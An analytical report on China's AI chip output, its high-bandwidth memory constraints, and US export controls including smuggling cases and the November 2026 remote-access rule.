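CXMT makes little HBM but is expanding quickly. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT should have enough money to expand. It listed in Shanghai in July 2026 and earned most of the 117.2 billion yuan in profit that China's listed memory makers made in the first half of the year, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). But those profits came from a worldwide rise in memory prices, which also gives CXMT less commercial reason to move production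 lines from ordinary memory to HBM, a product it is still learning to make.

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought slower memory was unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale. Huawei nevertheless put slower memory, something resembling the LPDDR used in phones, into the 950PR and gave that chip the part of the work that depends least on memory speed. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's output in 2026. The 950PR still needs chips with faster memory beside it to generate the answers, so slower memory can only partly replace HBM.

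The shortage was severe by the autumn. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E, one of the faster types, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). At that price, the 950DT's four stacks of memory would cost $16,000, as much as DeepSeek was reportedly paying for the entire chip. The reported price is plausible only if Huawei pays much less for its memory, most likely by buying it from CXMT.

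Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will need even more memory. Huawei has brought it forward by three quarters, to early 2027, with 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Eight of the largest common HBM3E stacks would provide almost exactly that capacity and bandwidth. Stan, relaying a report by The Information, writes that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules. If the report is right, Huawei's faster schedule depends on memory that no Chinese company can yet make in sufficient quantity.

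Huawei is also designing its own memory. In February 2027 it will present a type of HBM with twice as many data connections as the current standard, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). A conference paper shows that Huawei's engineers understand the problem, but not that a factory can make millions of stacks.

### How 1.5 million chips come to less than 4% of Nvidia's output

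Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 chip production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The table converts those estimates to H100 equivalents (H100e). The 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit number format used to rate the 950, so its rating of 0.79 H100e is based on 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
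| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM obtained earlier | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Nvidia's total of 23 million H100e is about 26 times as large, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and each does nearly seven times as much arithmetic.

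More than 40% of Huawei's total output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and many of the logic dies in its 910C chip also came from TSMC. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory and dies made by SMIC, its output would be closer to 2% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's total could be somewhat too high or too low. Lockwood's figures for the two versions of the 950PR are 919 trillion and 804 trillion 8-bit operations a second, not the full 1,000 trillion. If every 950PR were the slower version, Huawei's total would be about 806,000 H100e, or 3.5% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI acknowledges that the amount of smuggled memory is highly speculative, but even at the upper end of its range of uncertainty, Huawei's total is only 6% of Nvidia's. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

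Other figures for Huawei's output seem to conflict with this one because they count dies rather than chips. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* reported a 2025 plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for about 800,000 two-die chips. The plan included dies that Huawei already had in stock, according to IEEE ComSoc.

### What could change by 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's forecasts for later years mostly concern how much HBM China will be able to make.

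| Scenario | Main assumptions | Huawei's output | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | CXMT reaches 100,000 HBM wafers a month and Huawei gets 65% of its HBM | Just under 1 million H100e | About 1% |
| 2028, massive smuggling | Huawei also obtains ten times as much foreign HBM, for more than $40 billion | About 11 million H100e | About 11% |
| 2030, rapid expansion | China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% for HBM | 12–18 million H100e | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

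The first scenario leaves out smuggled memory, the old stockpile and any chip like the 950PR that doesn't use HBM, which is why it looks strangely low next to the 880,000 H100e Huawei was already making in 2026. Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold in two years. Huawei's published plans include no HBM-free successor to the 950PR, but it could easily change them if the shortage continued, and the 1% would then be too low.

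Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT reaches each production target only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that is just starting production, but without them, the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM would be about 2% of Nvidia's output instead of 0.5%.

More memory would not be enough for China to catch up, because Nvidia's chips are also improving. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a compute gap of almost 200 to 1. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory lead to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and its lead in compute per gigabyte to grow to nine times, leaving a compute gap of about 100 to 1. The 2028 gap in memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers,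 would be about 32 to 1.

Huawei plans to double the arithmetic speed of its chips with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which lead to more failures. Even if Huawei succeeds, the 970 will only come close to Nvidia's B200, which appeared in late 2024.

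In the longer term, Huawei hopes to stack logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists this as one of three ways Huawei is trying to catch up, along with larger clusters and its own memory. Two layers of 5-nanometre-class circuits could hold as many transistors per square millimetre as a single layer from a much more advanced process, though they would use more power and give off more heat. Both dies must work for the stack to work, so at Epoch AI's defect rate, about half of the stacks made from two small phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies.

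Huawei has therefore started by stacking logic in phone chips, and it reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre in its 2026 chip. It does not plan to stack logic in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Nvidia reportedly intends to do so in 2028, using a TSMC process several generations ahead of SMIC's.

Patel and colleagues were more optimistic about SMIC than these forecasts might suggest. They calculated that if Huawei had unlimited HBM, SMIC could supply the logic for more than five million 910Cs in 2026, or about four million H100e, though this would still be only 17% of Nvidia's output. They also expected that factories they believed Huawei owned might soon produce more than SMIC. On this view, solving the HBM shortage would let China make several times as many AI chips, so Washington should worry more about how fast CXMT progresses on HBM than about SMIC's process technology.

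Chinese output might grow a lot in absolute terms even if it remains small next to Nvidia's. In the 2030 scenario, Huawei would make between half and four-fifths as much compute in a year as Nvidia made in 2026. That would be enough to train many models of the size American labs were training in 2026. Whether it would make China a peer depends on how far the frontier had moved by then. If Nvidia's output grew fourfold between 2028 and 2030, as Epoch AI expects it to do between 2026 and 2028, Huawei's would be only 3% to 5% as large. The scenario is also generous to China, because it assumes total Chinese memory production of two million wafers a month in 2030, while one forecast is 1.4 million.

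### Cambricon and the smaller makers

Huawei is the largest of a growing number of Chinese AI chip designers. Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for more than half of Cambricon's orders. A source told Reuters that Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance in 2026, to 100,000 chips, and gave up some chips it had meant to use itself. Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren also sell AI chips, and Alibaba and Baidu design their own.

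These companies give customers more choice but add less to China's total output than might be expected from how many there are. They compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory, so when one company makes more chips, another often has to make fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI compute production. If that is right, all Chinese makers together would produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, a little under 5% of Nvidia's output. The American lead is even larger because Google, AMD and others also produce AI chips.

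Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn of 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, based on the data Huawei had, but was still far from meeting domestic demand. He urged suppliers to work faster and produce more, and said Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad, 虎嗅网 reports. He gave no market share. Passing Nvidia in China is less of an achievement than it sounds, because export rules and Beijing's own policy had by then nearly closed the market to Nvidia.

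### Production is not the same as compute

China has far more compute than its own factories have supplied, because Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips for years and still get some. A country's compute changes from year to year like this:

compute at year's end = compute at the start + domestic production + imports − exports − chips taken out of use

Estimates of national shares of AI compute agree that the United States is far ahead. Patel and colleagues put the US share at more than 70% of the world's working AI compute in September 2025. In a March 2026 Caixin commentary, *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters*, Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at the Chinese broker Yuekai Securities, gives the United States 75% and China 15%. Colin Kahl's figures are close to these, at 70% and 10%.

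None of the three comes with a full account of its method, so the difference between 10% and 15% may not mean much. Analysts usually either convert chip sales to a common unit and assign them to countries, or add up the data centres they know about. Official sales figures leave out smuggled chips, and Chinese companies disclose little about their data centres, so either method could miss some of China's compute.

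The results also depend on whether analysts count chips by the country they are in or by their owner's country. Kahl counted by the owner's country. If a Chinese lab rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chips count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership, so neither method measures how much compute Chinese labs can use.

China's share of the world's existing AI compute is around three times its factories' share of new production. If the world's AI compute doubled in a year and China received only 5% of the new chips, its share would fall from 15% to 10%, even though it would have a third more compute than before. To stay at 15%, it would have to get about two-thirds of its new compute from abroad.

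## What the US export controls forbid and how chips still reach Chinese firms

American law restricts China's access to the foreign compute it needs to keep its share of the world's total. Chinese firms get this compute by buying weaker chips that the rules allow, better ones under licence, or smuggled ones, and by renting chips in other countries. The balance between these routes has shifted several times since 2022, often because Washington changed the rules.

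### Licences, the Entity List and foreign-made goods

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It publishes a list of sensitive goods that exporters need a licence to send to certain countries. For advanced AI chips going to China, BIS normally applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses a licence unless the exporter makes an exceptional case. Since November 2023, these chips have also needed a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, even if the buyer will use them in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, although it had stopped enforcing some newer rules a year earlier, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

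The Entity List names organisations instead of goods. An exporter may need a licence to send a listed company almost any American product, including chips too slow for the general rules to cover. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. A listed firm can try to buy through a newly founded company, and BIS has to discover that company before adding it to the list.

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made outside the United States with American technology, software or machines. TSMC's factories use American machines, so a chip can need a US licence even if it travels straight from Taiwan to China. BIS adds numbered footnotes to some Entity List entries to show which version of the rule applies. Under a "footnote 4" entry, a foundry needs a licence before it sends chips to the listed company. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries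 Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS used such entries against two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries.

A restriction on making chips for a particular company works only if the foundry knows who its real customer is. Huawei had been under such a restriction since 2020, yet TSMC made many of the dies in its Ascend 910C, on orders from another company. In January 2025 BIS therefore told foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or the designer has BIS's approval.

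### How the rules measure a chip

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were basically its A100 and H100 with slower links.

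A year later BIS dropped the condition about links and banned both chips. It also began to limit performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its die area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could sell small, fast chips that each stayed under the TPP limit, and the buyer could combine them.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

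TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Its die covers about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. A chip needs a licence if it meets any of the tests below.

| Test | The H20's figures | Does the H20 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800 | 2,368 | No |
| TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No, by 32 points of TPP |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No, because of its density |

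The H20's TPP is less than half the best-known limit of 4,800, but only 1.3% below the limit that applies to chips of its density.

None of these tests measures memory, so the H20 could be given fast memory, which makes it good at running models. It can read 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it can write an answer for a single user up to a fifth faster. The H20 is much worse at work that depends on arithmetic, such as training models and processing long inputs. A lab would need nearly seven H20s to match the peak training speed of one H100.

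Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the fastest chip available in the United States, Nvidia's B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could freely sell to China. But the B300's memory is only twice as fast as the H20's. The controls therefore hindered training models much more than using them to generate answers. Reasoning models have made generating answers more important since BIS set the limits.

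### The memory and machine controls of December 2024

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from a processor if it moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory stack. A stack of HBM3 moves about 819 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which puts it at more than three times the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues think sales of the older HBM2 generally remain possible, while later versions need a licence.

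The memory rule was meant to stop Huawei from building its own chips. It does not apply to HBM that the manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. Samsung needs a licence to sell HBM3 to Huawei, but the same memory could go to China inside an Nvidia H20 as long as the H20 itself did not need a licence.

The same package restricted 24 more types of chipmaking machine. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). For some of the listed companies, it created a new "footnote 5", which can require foreign manufacturers to get an American licence before selling them chipmaking machines that depend on American technology, even if the machines are built abroad. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls, so the United States still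 relies on their governments to restrict many of the most important machines.

### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip did not meet any of the published tests. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The government changed its mind in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20, and they later discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

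President Trump went much further in December 2025, when he said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, which is more than three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Its memory is also faster than the H100's or the H20's. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' measure, the gap between the best chip in the United States and the best one available to China fell from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

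Trump wanted the government to receive 25% of the revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States. The government may have chosen an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The easier licensing terms apply only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country, where the tariff applies, before going to China under those terms.

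H200 sales still need a license under the rule that put this into effect on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, just qualifies. This time BIS did limit memory bandwidth, but it set the limit above the H200's 4,800 gigabytes a second.

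The seller must also meet several conditions:

- Sales to China cannot delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country.
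- The buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely.

Under the rule, Alibaba could apply for H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou with some hope of success, but BIS would still apply a presumption of denial to the same chips for an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia.

By November 2026, Washington had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China. The compute they would add depends on the type of chip. If all were H200s, they would add about 900,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), slightly more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The same number of H20s would add only about 135,000 H100e. The volume cap is a reason to suspect a mixture, because under it Nvidia could sell 900,000 H200s to China only after shipping 1.8 million to American customers.

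Beijing has limited imports of the H200, and it is unclear how many approved chips have arrived. The American and Chinese governments can each block a sale, so the amount of compute China gets from these sales depends on Beijing's choices as well as Washington's.

### Smuggled chips

Enforcing export controls depends on knowing where chips go after they are sold. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves provide no means of verifying how a buyer uses a chip or detecting that it has moved to another country. BIS has to rely on paperwork, visits and what sellers know about their customers.

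Estimates of smuggling are rough. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most were H100s, that would have been a substantial addition to China's computing power, though small compared with what American companies bought.

The best-known prosecutions involve far fewer chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud over about $390 million worth of servers that were sent from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Criminal cases cover only the smuggling that investigators discover and can prove, so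 they are a better guide to how the trade works than to its size. In both cases, prosecutors say the accused gave false information about who would receive the goods.

Even when nobody is caught, smuggled chips are more expensive for a Chinese lab and come without the manufacturer's support, and the lab cannot be sure of getting enough identical ones for a large training cluster. A company that needs thousands of new chips in one place has good reason to rent them abroad instead.

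### Renting chips in South-East Asia

For years, Chinese firms could legally rent computing power abroad. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese lab could therefore train its models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia, even though sending those chips to China required a licence. Chinese labs got much of the compute for their frontier models this way, according to people at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

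The Biden administration tried to limit the spread of such data centres in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not issue a replacement for 18 months. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

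The Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance on 31 May 2026 that closed little of this gap. It restated that exporters needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But a Singaporean or Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers, and data centres that otherwise followed the rules could keep operating.

Rented chips give China access to compute but not control over it, because the owner can end the contract and the US government can pressure the owner. Renting can help a Chinese lab match an American model, but it doesn't bring China closer to parity with the US in chip supply.

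### Megaspeed and the Nvidia affair

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. US investigators suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China itself, which would be illegal. Press reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At $40,000 a chip, that would buy up to 300,000 chips, so diverting even a tenth of them would be a much bigger operation than the one the Justice Department broke up in 2025. Megaspeed says it obeys all applicable laws, including the US export controls.

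ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the government's account of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, who used to lead the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

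The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom press reports have linked to Chinese intelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four government agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which had the final say, had not. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang later that month, with Trump's support.

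On 3 December Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China. He blamed the supply chain, saying the chips go astray somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer", and said that Nvidia had complied with the law.

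Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Nvidia had tried to inspect the computers it supplied, which often stay in boxes for weeks or months before installation. Megaspeed blocked some of the checks, and Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that he denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy, but had not told Nvidia's board or the government about their relationship.

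The testimony confirms that smuggling happens but gives little idea of how much. It also shows that Nvidia is a weak check on smuggling, since it could refuse further sales to a customer that would not open its boxes but could not find out what was in them or get the chips back.

Some senators were as interested in the government's conduct as in Nvidia's. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

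### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new restrictions on 16 November, days after Huang's resignation and as Trump left to meet China's president, Xi Jinping. In an unusual public statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it. The rule took effect on 19 November.

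Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the US government considers likely transit points to China. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States for their own use are exempt, but the exporter has to report them.

Another part is about customers and applies worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, equivalent to about 760 H100s or about 220 B300s, which would fill three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

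The threshold is low enough to rule out frontier training. The 100-billion-parameter model in the opening section would take about 17 days to train on 10,000 H100s, but about seven and a half months on 760. An operator cannot get around the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in data centres that share their work over a network. A Chinese company could still rent a permitted amount from each of several unconnected operators. That would be of little use for training one large model, but it could serve customers' requests, which separate sites can handle independently.

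BIS controls the chips that go into the data centre rather than declaring renting an export. The controls include chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later decides to rent to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it may not persuade one that already has all the chips it wants.

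The licence requirement for data centres exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, because the Commerce Department does not think these systems pose the same threat. But Alibaba is an online retailer that also develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance owns TikTok and is also a major AI developer. The same chip can be used to recommend videos or train a language model. Whether the exemption becomes a loophole depends on how well data centre operators, or BIS, can tell which of these a customer is doing.

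Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than putting one company on the Entity List. That is plausible, since listing Megaspeed would have stopped it but left its competitors free to take over its customers. The rule's critics also have legal grounds for complaint. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made "contestable" claims about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal, and operators had good reason to think the arrangements were lawful after the advice of 2009 and 2014. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

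### Bills in Congress and controls on models

Many members of Congress want restrictions that a president cannot relax so easily. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. It would give BIS clear authority over chip rentals, which the November rule restricts only by controlling the supply of chips. A Senate proposal would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

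Two other bills have bipartisan support, according to AP. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China, adding a step to decisions like the one to allow the H200. The Chip Security Act would target smuggling by requiring a way to check where exported chips are. Such checks would provide some of what Ansari finds missing from the controls, but a customer in Beijing could still use a chip in Malaysia remotely.

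In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export controls to restrict access to AI models. It ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. In November BIS formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its general control on the export of model weights, but the June order had shown that the department could restrict a particular model without such a control.

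## Whether the controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance

CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists three aims of Washington's controls: to cut China off from high-end AI chips, from the tools it would need to make its own chips, and from the Western components Chinese toolmakers would need to build those tools.

Supporters say the controls deny China compute it would otherwise have now and leave it dependent on worse chips. Critics say the controls have given Huawei a protected market, pushed Chinese labs to get more out of each chip, and cost American companies revenue that pays for research. Both could be right, because China could have less compute than it would have had without the controls and still be closer to self-reliance in chips. The amount of compute Chinese labs can use matters for parity of access and power, while faster chip development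 matters mainly for parity of supply.

### Who makes each claim

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued for denying China advanced chips, saying the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in them. Anthropic and Chris McGuire now argue the same. Officials who wrote the controls have their reputations at stake, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that the controls hold back.

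Nvidia is the best-known company on the other side. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the United States benefits most when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology. He also said America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, which would still allow Nvidia to sell older chips to China. Nvidia has a lot of market share to regain there. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at 90% or more before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips had 41% of the market, and Huawei made about half of those.

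Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip development over the medium and long term.

### The case for selling chips to China

A Chinese lab that cannot buy from Nvidia has to consider Huawei. If it switches, its engineers rewrite their code for Huawei's chips and report faults, which helps Huawei improve its software for the next customer. Chan warns of "a closed AI development loop that excludes U.S. technology". Supporters of chip sales to China think that good American chips would keep Chinese labs on Nvidia's software and take revenue from Huawei. Washington could also still cut off the supply later.

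Selling American chips to China hurts Huawei only if they replace Huawei's chips instead of adding to them. Suppose Alibaba buys 100,000 H200s, worth about 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), instead of 100,000 Ascend 950s, worth about 50,000. If Huawei cannot find another buyer and makes fewer chips, China gains a net 50,000 H100e and Huawei loses business. If another Chinese company buys the Ascends, China gains the full 100,000 and Huawei loses nothing.

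In 2026, American chips sold to China were much more likely to add to the country's supply than to replace Huawei's sales, because Huawei could not meet demand and a memory shortage limited its production. Sales of American chips will hurt Huawei more once it can make more chips than it can sell.

Beijing can also stop the sales, as its limits on the H20 and H200 showed, so Huawei's protected market is partly a result of Chinese policy. Even after Washington began approving large sales, Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Companies often leave uncertain sales out of their forecasts, but Nvidia was not counting on these.

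Renewed chip sales would not remove Chinese companies' fear of another ban. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to replace American technology, involving more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen. A company that has seen Washington ban the H20, allow it again and then approve a better chip has good reason to keep a Chinese supplier.

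### What the controls have cost American companies

China bought 31.4% of the world's chips in 2022, and American companies supplied 53.4% of that market, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. American sales in China were therefore worth about 17% of the world chip market, although the controls cover only some of those chips. CSIS's worst case is a "death spiral" in which lower sales leave less money for research, American chips become less competitive, and sales fall again. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives a similar warning based on an economic model of a hypothetical break with the Chinese market, not of the controls in force.

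The main measured evidence of harm comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) identified 732 Chinese organisations that the Commerce Department had put on its export control lists. They used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers, then compared these suppliers with unaffected ones of similar size in the same industry.

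Affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% more than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with similar firms. They cut ties with some Chinese customers that were not on the lists, probably for fear that these customers would pass goods on to listed firms. In the following three years they did not find replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries.

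The $130 billion figure comes from Crosignani and colleagues, who measured what happened to suppliers in many industries when the US government added their Chinese customers to its export control lists. CSIS presents it as the result of the October 2022 chip controls, but it is not an estimate of what the AI chip rules cost. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, which counts against the idea of a death spiral.

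CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, examined research spending at the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares. Schumacher used the companies' calls with investors to identify those affected by the controls, and compared each company's spending in the two years before the controls with the two years after.

| Controls | Rise in research spending, affected companies | Rise in research spending, other companies |
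|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing in 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Chip and machine controls of October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

The controls probably did not cause the larger rise after 2022. The affected companies tended to sell products for AI data centres, so they gained most from the AI boom, which is the first of Schumacher's four explanations. He also used the index's membership in September 2024, near the end of the period, which may have favoured companies that had done well. The companies might have spent more on research if they had kept their Chinese sales, but the controls did not stop their research budgets from growing fast.

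Nvidia's results suggest the same. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, although it had lost most of its Chinese market. As long as other customers will buy almost everything Nvidia can make, selling more to China would add little revenue. Losing China would hurt Nvidia much more if demand elsewhere fell.

### What happened to Chinese companies on the Entity List

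Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied just under 150 Chinese companies on the Entity List. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They compared the companies with more than 2,000 similar ones that were not on the list, using accounts from 2012 to 2024:

effect of listing = change at listed companies − change at similar unlisted companies

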